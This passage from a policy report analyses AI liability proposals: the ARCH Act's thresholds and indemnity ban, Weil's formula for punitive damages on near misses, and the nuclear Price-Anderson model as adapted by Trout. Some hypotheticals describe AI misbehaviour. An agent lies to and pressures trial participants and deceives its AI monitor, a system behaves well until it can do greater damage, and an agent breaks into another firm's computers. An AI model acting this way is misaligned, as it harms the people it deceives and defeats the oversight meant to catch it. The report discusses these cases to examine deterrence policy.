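Both contracts generally cap what either side owes the other at the previous twelve months' fees, but neither applies this cap to the indemnities. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for the actions those agents take on their behalf.

If the software firm in the chemical plant example paid its developer $200,000 a year, terms like these could leave it owing the developer $2 billion. If the firm sued the developer over its own losses, it could usually recover no more than $200,000. The ARCH Act would void the indemnity. This would protect the firm from ruin but hardly change the developer's costs, because the firm could not have paid $2 billion anyway. The developer would lose more when the customer is an oil company or a large bank, which could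 pay more of what it owed.

The ban covers only liability under the Act, so customers could still have to indemnify a developer for negligence claims or for any accident below the thresholds. It also binds only the courts of the state that passes it. Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe require arbitration in San Francisco under California law, and an arbitrator there might enforce an indemnity that a court in the customer's home state would reject. The Act overrides arbitration clauses for claims brought under it, but a developer's demand for an indemnity may not count as such a claim, and federal law generally protects arbitration agreements from state interference.

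The Act may also unintentionally void developers' liability insurance. It voids any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer for liability under the Act, which is what liability insurers promise to do. A judge would probably infer an exception for insurance, because the clause appears among provisions meant to protect customers. But a state that wants disaster victims to get paid should write the exception into the text.

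Other proposals would also restrict such contracts. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress establish joint and several liability for AI harms and consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities. Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal discussion draft of March 2026 includes joint and several liability and would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

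### Losses just below the threshold

A disaster that killed 99 people, seriously injured 499 more and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet none of the Act's numerical thresholds. Unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure, its victims would have to rely on existing law. If one more person died, the developer would be strictly liable under the Act.

This sudden jump in liability distorts the developer's incentive to take care. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of destroying $900 million of property. Spending $30 million on monitoring would cut the probability to 4% and the expected harm from $90 million to $36 million. The spending is worthwhile, but the Act gives the developer no reason to do it, because an accident of that size falls below the threshold.

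The opposite happens just above the threshold. If the agent has a 10% chance of destroying $1.1 billion of property, the developer could spend $50 million on a safeguard that limits the damage to $900 million. This reduces the expected harm by only $20 million, so it wastes money from society's point of view. But it cuts the developer's expected liability under the Act from $110 million to zero. A developer confident of defeating any negligence claim would buy the safeguard.

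A legislature could make the jump to strict liability gradual by having the developer pay a larger share of the loss as the harm grows. It could also abolish the threshold, as Aguirre would, but that would bring in thousands of small claims. Tsalidis's approach makes the bill less frightening to companies whose models cause only ordinary accidents, but victims of most accidents gain nothing from it.

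### Losses too large to pay

The Act doesn't cap damages, require developers to carry insurance, or provide for punitive damages. It also has no compliance defence, so a developer that obeyed every safety regulation would owe as much as one that ignored them. Developers therefore still have a reason to take precautions that regulators haven't thought of.

The Future of Life Institute argues for the Act on the ground that some failures would be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. Many of these would also be too large for a developer, and the Act adds no deterrence for losses beyond what it can pay. Joint and several liability helps only if another frontier developer is in the chain and can still pay. The Act is therefore likely to work best for disasters that cost more than about $1 billion but no more than the defendants can pay.

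Victims can still seek punitive damages under ordinary law, because the Act preserves other claims. The state's attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involves critical infrastructure, so a blackout could lead to a larger penalty per violation than an epidemic. The Act doesn't define what counts as a violation of its liability rule, which requires payment for harm but doesn't prohibit any conduct.

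The attorney general's power to seek injunctions seems to have limited use. If a violation occurs only when a model has caused a catastrophe, a court couldn't order a developer to stop beforehand. Aguirre, by contrast, wants injunctions that would halt dangerous training before anyone is hurt.

### Terms that the Act doesn't define

The Act repeatedly uses "high-capability AI model" without defining it, and its numbered definitions skip from (3) to (5). Tsalidis probably means a frontier model. But the open-weight rule uses the undefined term, so a developer that published its weights could argue that the rule covers only some frontier models.

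The exemption for narrow tools has the same fault. It provides that a model built and used for one well-defined task isn't a "high-capability" model, but on a literal reading the model could still be a frontier model. The summary excludes narrow tools, though, so the intention is evident and a court would probably follow it.

The infrastructure threshold covers disruption of "any model or asset" on which the state depends. The federal definition refers to systems and assets, so someone may have replaced "system" with "model" throughout the draft. Under this wording, an outage of a widely used AI model might itself count as catastrophic harm.

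"Significant disruption" and "damage to property" need definitions more urgently because they determine who gets paid. If an agent wipes the files of 50,000 companies, the damage might reach $1 billion only if lost data counts as property. It is also unclear whether a company can claim for sales lost during a blackout once the infrastructure threshold is met.

### Reception

No state legislature appears to have introduced the ARCH Act by late November 2026, and neither supporters nor critics seem to have published a response to it. This may be partly because most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by July. The institute is also offering states an alternative, set out in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), that would treat frontier models as products.

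Some members of Congress have meanwhile proposed liability based on fault. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers knew or had reason to know of the agents' hacking abilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

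The ARCH Act could reach widely even if few states adopt it. It applies if a victim lives in the state, if some of the harm happens there, or if the model was available or accessible there. Deaths anywhere count towards the threshold. On a literal reading, a single small state could open its courts to the victims of a disaster in another country, although constitutional limits on the reach of state law and state courts would probably prevent the most distant claims.

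## Weil's proposal: punitive damages for uninsurable risk

A developer that would go bankrupt after causing a thousand deaths has no further financial reason to avoid causing a million. US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a thousand deaths would be a $10 billion loss and a million deaths a $10 trillion loss. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets and insurance has a new system with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, and $50 million of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million in expected payments.

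*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if no court could collect compensation after the event, because nobody is left to sue, the legal system has collapsed, or the loss exceeds what the developer and its insurers can pay. He combines the punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and was due to present the same package in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

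### A clinical trial as a near miss

Weil's usual example is an AI agent that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The agent can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it lies to people and pressures them into taking part. In the version in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), it also deceives a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the agent carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

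The agent in this story had only the goal of finishing its trial, and people caught it. Weil worries that a system with more ambitious goals and a better understanding of its situation might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The developer presumably wouldn't have released its agent without believing it was trustworthy, so it probably couldn't have been confident that the agent would fail in such a limited way. If the developer could show good grounds for that confidence, the punitive damages would be smaller.

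In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host asked Weil what exactly the trial was a near miss for. Weil said it depends on what the agent could do. If it couldn't have built a biological weapon, it didn't create much risk of one, however dishonest it was. An easier case would be an agent that tries to build such a weapon and makes a few people ill with a germ that fails to spread.

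### The formula

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *S* | punitive damages for this plaintiff |
| *N* | total uninsurable harm to expect from the developer's conduct: the probability of each uninsurable outcome times its cost, added up |
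| *CP* | this plaintiff's compensatory damages |
| *CT* | total payable harm to expect from the same conduct |
| *EP* | elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury |
| *EA* | average elasticity across all the payable harms |

The elasticity measures how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

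Suppose an office agent creates $600 million of expected uninsurable harm. It also has a 50% chance of breaking into another firm's computers and a 50% chance of paying the wrong supplier, and each would cause $10 million of payable harm. The expected payable harm, *CT*, is therefore $10 million. Preventing break-ins would reduce the uninsurable risk much more than preventing mistaken payments would.

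| | Break-in | Wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $10 million | $10 million |
| Elasticity | 1 | 0.2 |
| Punitive damages if it happens | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Expected punitive damages before release | $500 million | $100 million |

The expected punitive damages total $600 million, equal to the uninsurable harm that the agent creates. Most of that amount is for the break-in, so the developer has the strongest reason to prevent the kind of accident most closely connected with a catastrophe.

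### Why one award could reach $800 billion

Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. If each life is valued at $10 million, their deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. This leaves out any value that future generations would have had.

Suppose also that the system has a 10% chance of causing one payable accident, which would do $10 million of harm. *CP* is $10 million and *CT* is $1 million, so *CP/CT* is 10. There is only one kind of payable accident, so *EP* equals *EA* and the elasticities cancel. The punitive award is $800 billion. Before release, the developer has a 10% chance of paying it, an expected cost of $80 billion.

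In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, so without punitive damages it would probably go ahead. An expected liability of $80 billion would stop it.

Weil defines *CT* as the expected payable harm from the developer's conduct, but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. In the illustration, using the actual harm would raise *CT* from $1 million to $10 million and cut the award to $80 billion. The developer would then expect to pay only $8 billion and would release the system. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because a total award of $2 billion is enough only if the developer was certain to face such a case. If the chance was 10%, full deterrence would require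 $20 billion, or $200 million per participant. A statute should therefore use the expected harm, although a jury would then have to estimate how likely the accident was before it happened.

### Estimating a catastrophe that didn't happen

*N* is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. If they put the chance that a system could engineer a pandemic at 1%, and the chance that it would do so if it could at one in 10,000, the overall chance is one in a million. The total for the listed catastrophes is a minimum, since the evaluators may have missed some.

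The jury would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. The accident can help evaluators decide what to examine, and may reveal warning signs that the developer ignored, but it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely in hindsight. If anything, the accident makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it.

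No test can measure a one-in-a-million chance of extinction with much accuracy, and a tenfold error would change the $800 billion award to $80 billion or $8 trillion. Weil thinks such errors matter little as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the damages it expects on average. That would be right if the developer could pay any award, but if some awards exceed what it can pay, it will pay less on average than juries award. Suppose half of juries would award $80 billion and half $1.52 trillion, and the developer can pay at most $1 trillion. The average award would be $800 billion, but the developer would pay only $540 billion on average.

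The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler rule, in which punitive damages rise with how many danger signs from a fixed checklist are present. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary and thinks many of its items aren't yes-or-no questions, so juries would still need a lot of discretion. He would accept a simpler formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well, and a legislature could require juries to follow it.

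Weil also wants states to amend their wrongful death statutes. According to Weil, almost no US state lets anyone recover the value of a dead person's life to that person. Survivors can mainly claim for their own losses, such as lost financial support. Taken literally, this would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since there would be no survivors, though Weil doubts that a court would accept that result.

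### The limit of what a developer can pay

Hardly any developer could pay $800 billion. Even a company with a higher stock market value might lose much of that value after its system failed so badly. If the developer in the illustration can pay only $10 billion, its expected payment falls to $1 billion, or one-eightieth of the risk it creates.

Under Weil's condition for full deterrence, if a catastrophe would cost ten times as much as the largest payable award, near misses must be at least ten times as likely as catastrophes. For example, if the largest payable award is $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe requires at least a 1% chance of a near miss. Extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would require at least 80,000 near misses for every catastrophe. The illustration's ratio of 100,000 to one meets that condition, but only if the developer can pay awards of up to $1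 trillion.

Some risks are too large even for this method. Weil gives the example of a 5% chance of human extinction, which is an expected loss of $4 quadrillion on the same valuation.

Weil argues that partial deterrence may still be enough if the precautions are cheap. This is true only of precautions that also make near misses less likely. Suppose the developer with $10 billion could halve the extinction risk without changing the chance of a near miss. Damages under the formula would fall from $800 billion to $400 billion, but the developer would lose the same $10 billion either way. If the precaution also halved the chance of a near miss, it would save the developer $500 million in expected payments.

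### Insurance that grows with dangerous capabilities

Weil would therefore require developers to carry more liability insurance as their systems become more dangerous. A regulator would estimate the worst harm that a system could plausibly cause and use that estimate to set the amount of cover. The developer could proceed if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford, or persuaded investors to provide enough spare capital for it to cover the risk itself. These requirements would apply before training, when the regulator would have to predict the system's abilities, and before deployment, when it could test them.

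In the $800 billion illustration, an insurer that covered the whole award would have to charge at least $80 billion, because it would have a 10% chance of paying out. The developer would pay this premium before release rather than after a trial. A version with a hundredth of the risk would need a premium of about $800 million. The lower premium gives the developer a reason to prove that its system is safe, and the insurer has a reason to check the proof.

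The insurer might also restrain a company whose leaders don't believe in catastrophic risk. The AXRP host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that liability won't worry a developer that thinks its system is harmless. Weil replied that insurers are cautious by profession and would have to agree before the system went ahead.

Insurers can't yet offer nearly enough cover. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies are around $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would set the limit low at first and let developers prove that they can buy more insurance. If a developer obtained a $100 billion policy, ordinary compensation would apply to losses up to that amount, and punitive damages would address the risk of larger losses. Weil and colleagues, several of whom work for an insurance group, say the maximum size of an insurable risk may become a central question for insurers and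 policymakers.

Some states, including California and New York, generally don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. Weil's scheme would need an exception, because an insurer that didn't have to pay the award would have no reason to price the uninsurable risk. Geistfeld (2026) discusses a separate objection to strict liability, the cost of insurance, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*.

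Another problem with basing the required cover on the worst plausible harm is that no policy would be large enough for a system that could plausibly cause human extinction, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil seems to want a less automatic rule. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the regulator should be able to ask a court to block a system if the uninsurable risk is too large for punitive damages to address, or if near misses are too unlikely. The regulator could also impose other conditions on training or release.

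Insurance doesn't replace liability in this scheme. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise a Californian report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their risks. A company that never expects to lose in court has no reason to buy liability cover. If the law forces it to buy cover, the premium won't reflect the harm its systems do to other people.

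### Who pays, and whether compliance helps

If one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells it, Weil would apply strict liability to every company whose part was abnormally dangerous. The others, which he expects to include most firms that build applications on existing models, would be liable only for negligence. In many states, liability would be joint and several. The formula doesn't specify how the companies should divide the punitive damages.

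Compliance with regulation wouldn't be a defence. Weil wants any new AI safety statute to include a savings clause to keep it from displacing tort claims. Weil and Arnold argue that a safe harbour based on light duties, such as publishing information and hiring outside evaluators, would greatly weaken the incentive to take precautions that the law doesn't specifically require.

### The malice or recklessness requirement

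US courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which Weil compares to gross negligence. A developer that took every known precaution might be strictly liable for the injuries in the clinical trial, but would owe no punitive damages under current law. A plaintiff could argue that knowingly risking human extinction for profit is reckless. The argument might succeed if the developer's engineers had recorded an alarming estimate of the risk, but probably not if they had sincerely thought the system was safe.

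Weil thinks the requirement has little to do with deterrence. He relies on an argument by Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one in four victims of a fraud sues, the one who does should receive four times her loss, so that the fraudster pays for all the harm. This argument doesn't depend on malice, and Weil extends it to victims who couldn't sue because a catastrophe had killed them or destroyed the courts.

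Courts haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's argument in the decades since they made it, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his. Many people also think that punitive damages should express society's disapproval, which seems out of place when a company has been careful. Weil answers that state legislatures can remove the requirement, either for AI alone or for everyone. But he admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many state legislators fear opposition from technology companies. He is more hopeful about a time when politicians are considering a ban on advanced AI, because liability would then look like the moderate option.

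### The Supreme Court's limits

A statute can't remove the limits on punitive damages that the US Supreme Court has derived from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court struck down an award of $2 million in punitive damages on top of $4,000 in compensation to a man who had bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. It directed judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the punitive damages and the actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and warned that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

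Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the $800 billion award is 80,000 times. His best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. TXO had tried to cheat another company out of oil and gas royalties, and in the main opinion the justices took account of the millions that the scheme could have cost if it had worked. They also mentioned a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a pair of glasses, which seems very similar to a near miss.

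*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle than the ratios. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use such damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit, although it may consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible the company's conduct was. The Court also explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. In the extinction illustration, the plaintiff's own share of the risk is a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life worth $10 million, which comes to $10, so practically all of the $80 billion represents risk to other people.

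Weil could argue that his award charges the developer for a risk and doesn't punish it for injuries, since the catastrophe never happened. He also suggests that a statute would meet much of the Court's concern by giving companies fair notice of what they might owe. Notice would make punitive damages more predictable, and a formula would help more. But neither changes the rule about harm to people outside the lawsuit, so the formula would probably need a sympathetic Supreme Court to survive. A legislature might have more success with a civil penalty payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Weil has already proposed putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would at least avoid giving $20 million to someone who suffered $100,000 of harm.

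### Trout's objections

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) makes four objections to the proposal. One is that such punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate due process, and would require a change throughout tort law. Weil largely agrees that this describes what courts would have to do. A statute could confine the change to AI, but the due process objection would remain under *Williams*.

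Trout also doubts that anyone can easily find smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks. A very capable system might behave perfectly until it caused a disaster, or do harm so skilfully that nobody noticed. Weil answers that developers only need to expect that a near miss is likely enough to cost them money, even if they have never had one. He thinks failed attempts to seize resources, and systems that pursue only a short-term goal, could provide near misses. But he concedes that the scheme won't work well if near misses are rare, and nobody knows how common they will be.

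Another objection is that courts' estimates will be erratic and ignore much of the available information. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. A jury hears experts from both sides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it is better informed than a regulator who has to write rules beforehand. This is a good argument about judging how the system failed, but a jury can learn much less about the chance of extinction from an accident in a clinical trial.

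Trout's last objection is that developers would receive only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix, and might decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than spending on safety. Weil's general answer is that developers know their own systems best and will find the most effective precautions once they have to pay for the risks. This doesn't fully answer the point about lawyers. If a legal team could cut the chance of an $800 billion award from 10% to 5%, it would save the developer $40 billion in expected damages without making anyone safer. An insurer wouldn't correct this, because it also pays less when the lawyers win. Trout prefers a compulsory government indemnity scheme, with fees based on experts' estimates of the risk.

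### Hiding the small accidents

Weil acknowledges that a developer might also prevent near misses without reducing the larger risk. For example, it could train an agent to avoid the petty lies that customers catch, without making it any more trustworthy when a lot is at stake.

Weil's formula provides some protection. If the developer in the $800 billion illustration halves the chance of a near miss and does nothing else, *CT* halves and the award for each remaining case doubles. The expected punitive damages therefore stay at $80 billion unless the developer eliminates payable accidents entirely. But the protection fails once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. The table assumes that the developer can pay at most $1 trillion and that the extinction risk stays at one in a million.

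| Chance of a near miss | Award under the formula | Amount the developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $80 billion |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

By making near misses ten times rarer, the developer saves $70 billion in expected payments while the world stays just as dangerous.

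Weil's other safeguard is the elasticity, which shifts punitive damages towards accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. In the example of the office agent, the developer gains much more by preventing break-ins than by preventing bookkeeping errors. However, the formula only compares the payable harms with each other. If preventing any of them would barely reduce the uninsurable risk, the low elasticities cancel out, and the developer still gains most by hiding accidents. The regulator would then have to intervene.

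### Should liability be the centre of AI governance?

In a 2024 Lawfare article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation of frontier AI arrives. Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece, with regulation filling the gaps. His main reason is that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a regulator can't write rules that would achieve it. A developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait six months for better tools, even if no rule requires it.

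Weil has also campaigned for carbon taxes, but doesn't think a similar tax would work for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, while one AI system may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. Victims can also often identify the AI system that injured them, whereas tracing a flood to one company's emissions is nearly impossible. Weil's scheme lets developers choose their own precautions, but its insurance requirement still depends on a regulator and an insurer doing something close to measuring a system's risk before release, which Weil and Arnold say nobody can feasibly do.

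Van der Merwe and his co-authors worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, because AI also benefits people who never pay for it. Suppose a medical research system would earn its developer $2 million, give other people $5 million of benefits and cause $4 million of expected harm. Society would gain $3 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $2 million and so would abandon the system. Weil proposes paying the developer a grant or prize for the benefits to others while still charging it for the harm. This keeps the incentive to be careful, provided the government can identify which systems deserve the money.

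They also feared that courts would develop the law too slowly and that some developers would irrationally press on despite the threat of liability. Weil largely agrees. He wants legislatures to set the rules before the first major case, and he relies on insurers to restrain reckless companies. He calls the insurance requirement "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. His plan also includes a regulator that sets the required insurance cover and can ask a court to block a system, which makes it closer to his opponents' than the titles of his articles suggest.

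Weil accepts that some problems need other policies. Foreign developers may have no assets that an American court can seize, and a government that took over its AI companies would respond less to lawsuits than a private owner. Private developers may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers. Liability also misses indirect harm. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system in response, people harmed by OpenAI's system couldn't plausibly sue Meta.

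The two sides disagree most clearly about nuclear liability law. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to the cap, as a possible model for AI. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He argues that nuclear law can reasonably relieve operators of the largest losses because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that frontier AI developers most need to fear being liable for losses of that size.

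## The nuclear model: strict, capped and insured liability

If a US nuclear power plant releases radiation, its own insurer pays the first $500 million of the public's losses. The owners of all the country's large reactors share the rest, up to a total of about $16.3 billion. This system grew out of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because utilities and reactor makers wouldn't enter an industry where one accident could bankrupt them. Several scholars want something similar for AI, since its worst accidents could also cost more than any company can pay.

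### What a claimant has to prove

The 1957 Act didn't impose strict liability. Claimants relied on state law, which in many states required them to prove fault. In 1966 Congress added a "waiver of defences", which applies if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress, a claimant then has to show only an injury or property damage, the size of the loss, and a causal link to the radioactive material. The standard insurance and indemnity forms in the NRC's rules, published on eCFR, include the waiver, so operators can't avoid it by buying a different policy.

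No accident has yet triggered the waiver. The NRC decided that even the worst in US history, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, wasn't an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. State law governs lesser accidents, but a federal appeals court held in 1995 that federal radiation limits set the standard of care. This gave operators that stayed within those limits something close to a regulatory compliance defence. Obeying the regulations wouldn't help an operator after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Like the ARCH Act, the nuclear system reserves strict liability for the worst accidents, but it has a regulator decide which ones qualify.

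### One accident through the layers

The statute requires an operator to have "financial protection" as a condition of its licence. For large reactors, this now comes in two layers. First, the operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Second, if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than $500 million, the owner of every large reactor must contribute to the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

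The scheme includes 95 reactors, so the second layer totals about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise each reactor's maximum to $165.9 million and the total available to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

Arceneaux and colleagues collected engineers' estimates of how much the worst accident at various US plants would cost outside the plant. The estimates range from $6 billion to $57 billion. The table shows who would pay for a $6 billion accident and for a $40 billion one.

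| | $6 billion accident | $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $5.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Left for Congress to decide | nothing | $23.7 billion |
| Contribution per reactor | $57.9 million | $165.9 million |

Victims might have to wait for much of this money, because the law protects the owners' finances by limiting their contributions to $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, owners would take three years to pay each reactor's share of the cost of the smaller accident, and about seven years for the larger one.

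Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for the remaining $23.7 billion. It has declared a goal of full and prompt compensation, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

If the owner of the plant that caused the $6 billion accident has only one reactor, it contributes $57.9 million, or less than 1% of the total. The owner of a reactor a thousand miles away that had no part in the accident contributes the same amount.

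Punitive damages could make a reckless owner pay more, but the law restricts them. Congress barred such awards where the federal government must make indemnity payments for the defendant, according to a ruling in the Three Mile Island litigation published by FindLaw. Arceneaux and colleagues report that courts disagree about whether the ban protects every operator with an indemnity agreement or only those for whom the government would have to pay. The difference matters because the government has largely stopped backing large reactors financially. In 1957 it promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. By 1982 the industry's own two layers of coverage exceeded that combined $560 million, so the government's obligation effectively ended. On the narrower reading of the ban, most owners of large reactors could still face punitive damages.

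### Channelling liability to the operator

Suppose a defective valve causes a leak at a nuclear plant. Under the two main international agreements on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims can claim only from the plant's operator, a rule lawyers call legal channelling. The valve's maker owes them nothing, even if it was careless, and the operator can normally recover money from the maker only if their contract expressly allows it.

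In the United States, victims can still sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance and the industry's second layer cover what the maker owes. This arrangement, called economic channelling, gives the maker much the same financial protection while leaving state tort law in place. A later treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, includes an exception that allowed the United States to join without giving up economic channelling.

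Channelling is the opposite of joint and several liability, which gives victims more defendants to pursue. Channelling makes claims simpler and saves money because suppliers don't each need to insure against the same accident. But it gives a valve maker less reason to make good valves. The operator has to protect itself by inspecting the valves and choosing its suppliers carefully, which is feasible when it employs nuclear engineers.

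### What the system has paid

The insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses such as legal costs. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the litigation lasted until 2003.

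From 1957 to 2018 the industry's insurers paid about $522 million for 243 alleged incidents, mostly under policies that the Act required. No accident has reached the second layer. The record shows that the system can get money to evacuees quickly, but the parts designed for a catastrophe remain untested.

### Does the cap make operators careless?

Critics say the cap is an unjustified subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Utilities and suppliers have repeatedly told Congress that they probably wouldn't take part without a limit on liability. This partly supports the critics, because the cap would affect companies' decision to build only if it saved them money.

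The amount the cap saves reactor owners depends on the probability of a huge accident. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 5% over ten years, apparently for all US reactors together. Suppose that one in ten such accidents cost the public $40 billion. The expected loss from the $23.7 billion above the cap would then be about $12 million a year, or $125,000 per reactor, which is far less than the average site's insurance premium. However, an insurer would charge much more than the expected loss to cover such a rare and uncertain risk, so the cap may be worth more to owners than it costs the public on average. The estimate also depends on the engineers' probabilities being right.

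Operators have reasons to be careful besides liability. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid over liability claims. Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee safety. Japanese law placed no limit on the liability of nuclear operators before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but research described by Kierans and colleagues found that the country's system of oversight had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts about safety. Damages to the public exceeded $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to intervene financially.

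Insurers may also make operators more careful. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with their owners (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). A separate mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, covers damage to the plants. It requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case, after a utility did not act on its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

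The second layer gives owners a reason to accept this scrutiny, since each may have to pay for an accident at another owner's plant. But the evidence that insurers led owners to take better care comes mainly from case studies. The NRC was also inspecting and regulating the same plants, and nobody can observe how those plants would have performed without the insurers.

### Trout's design for AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar regime for developers of frontier models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the people and infrastructure affected. Smaller accidents would stay under other rules.

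After a critical occurrence, only the developer would be liable, however careful it had been. It could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses. Trout places liability on developers because he thinks they can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply, especially as systems become more autonomous and deployers understand them less than developers do. In the ARCH Act's chemical plant example, the victims could claim only from a developer, even if the plant's owner had ignored an alarm. This would simplify lawsuits but remove much of the owner's legal reason to pay attention.

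Developers would have to buy insurance up to a cap, which Trout wants lawmakers to set well above what any developer could pay on its own. Suppose the cap is $200 billion, and a developer with $10 billion in assets has a system with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $200 billion in damage. A $50 million safeguard would halve that chance.

| | Without insurance | With insurance priced at the expected loss |
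|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the developer without the safeguard | $10 million | $200 million |
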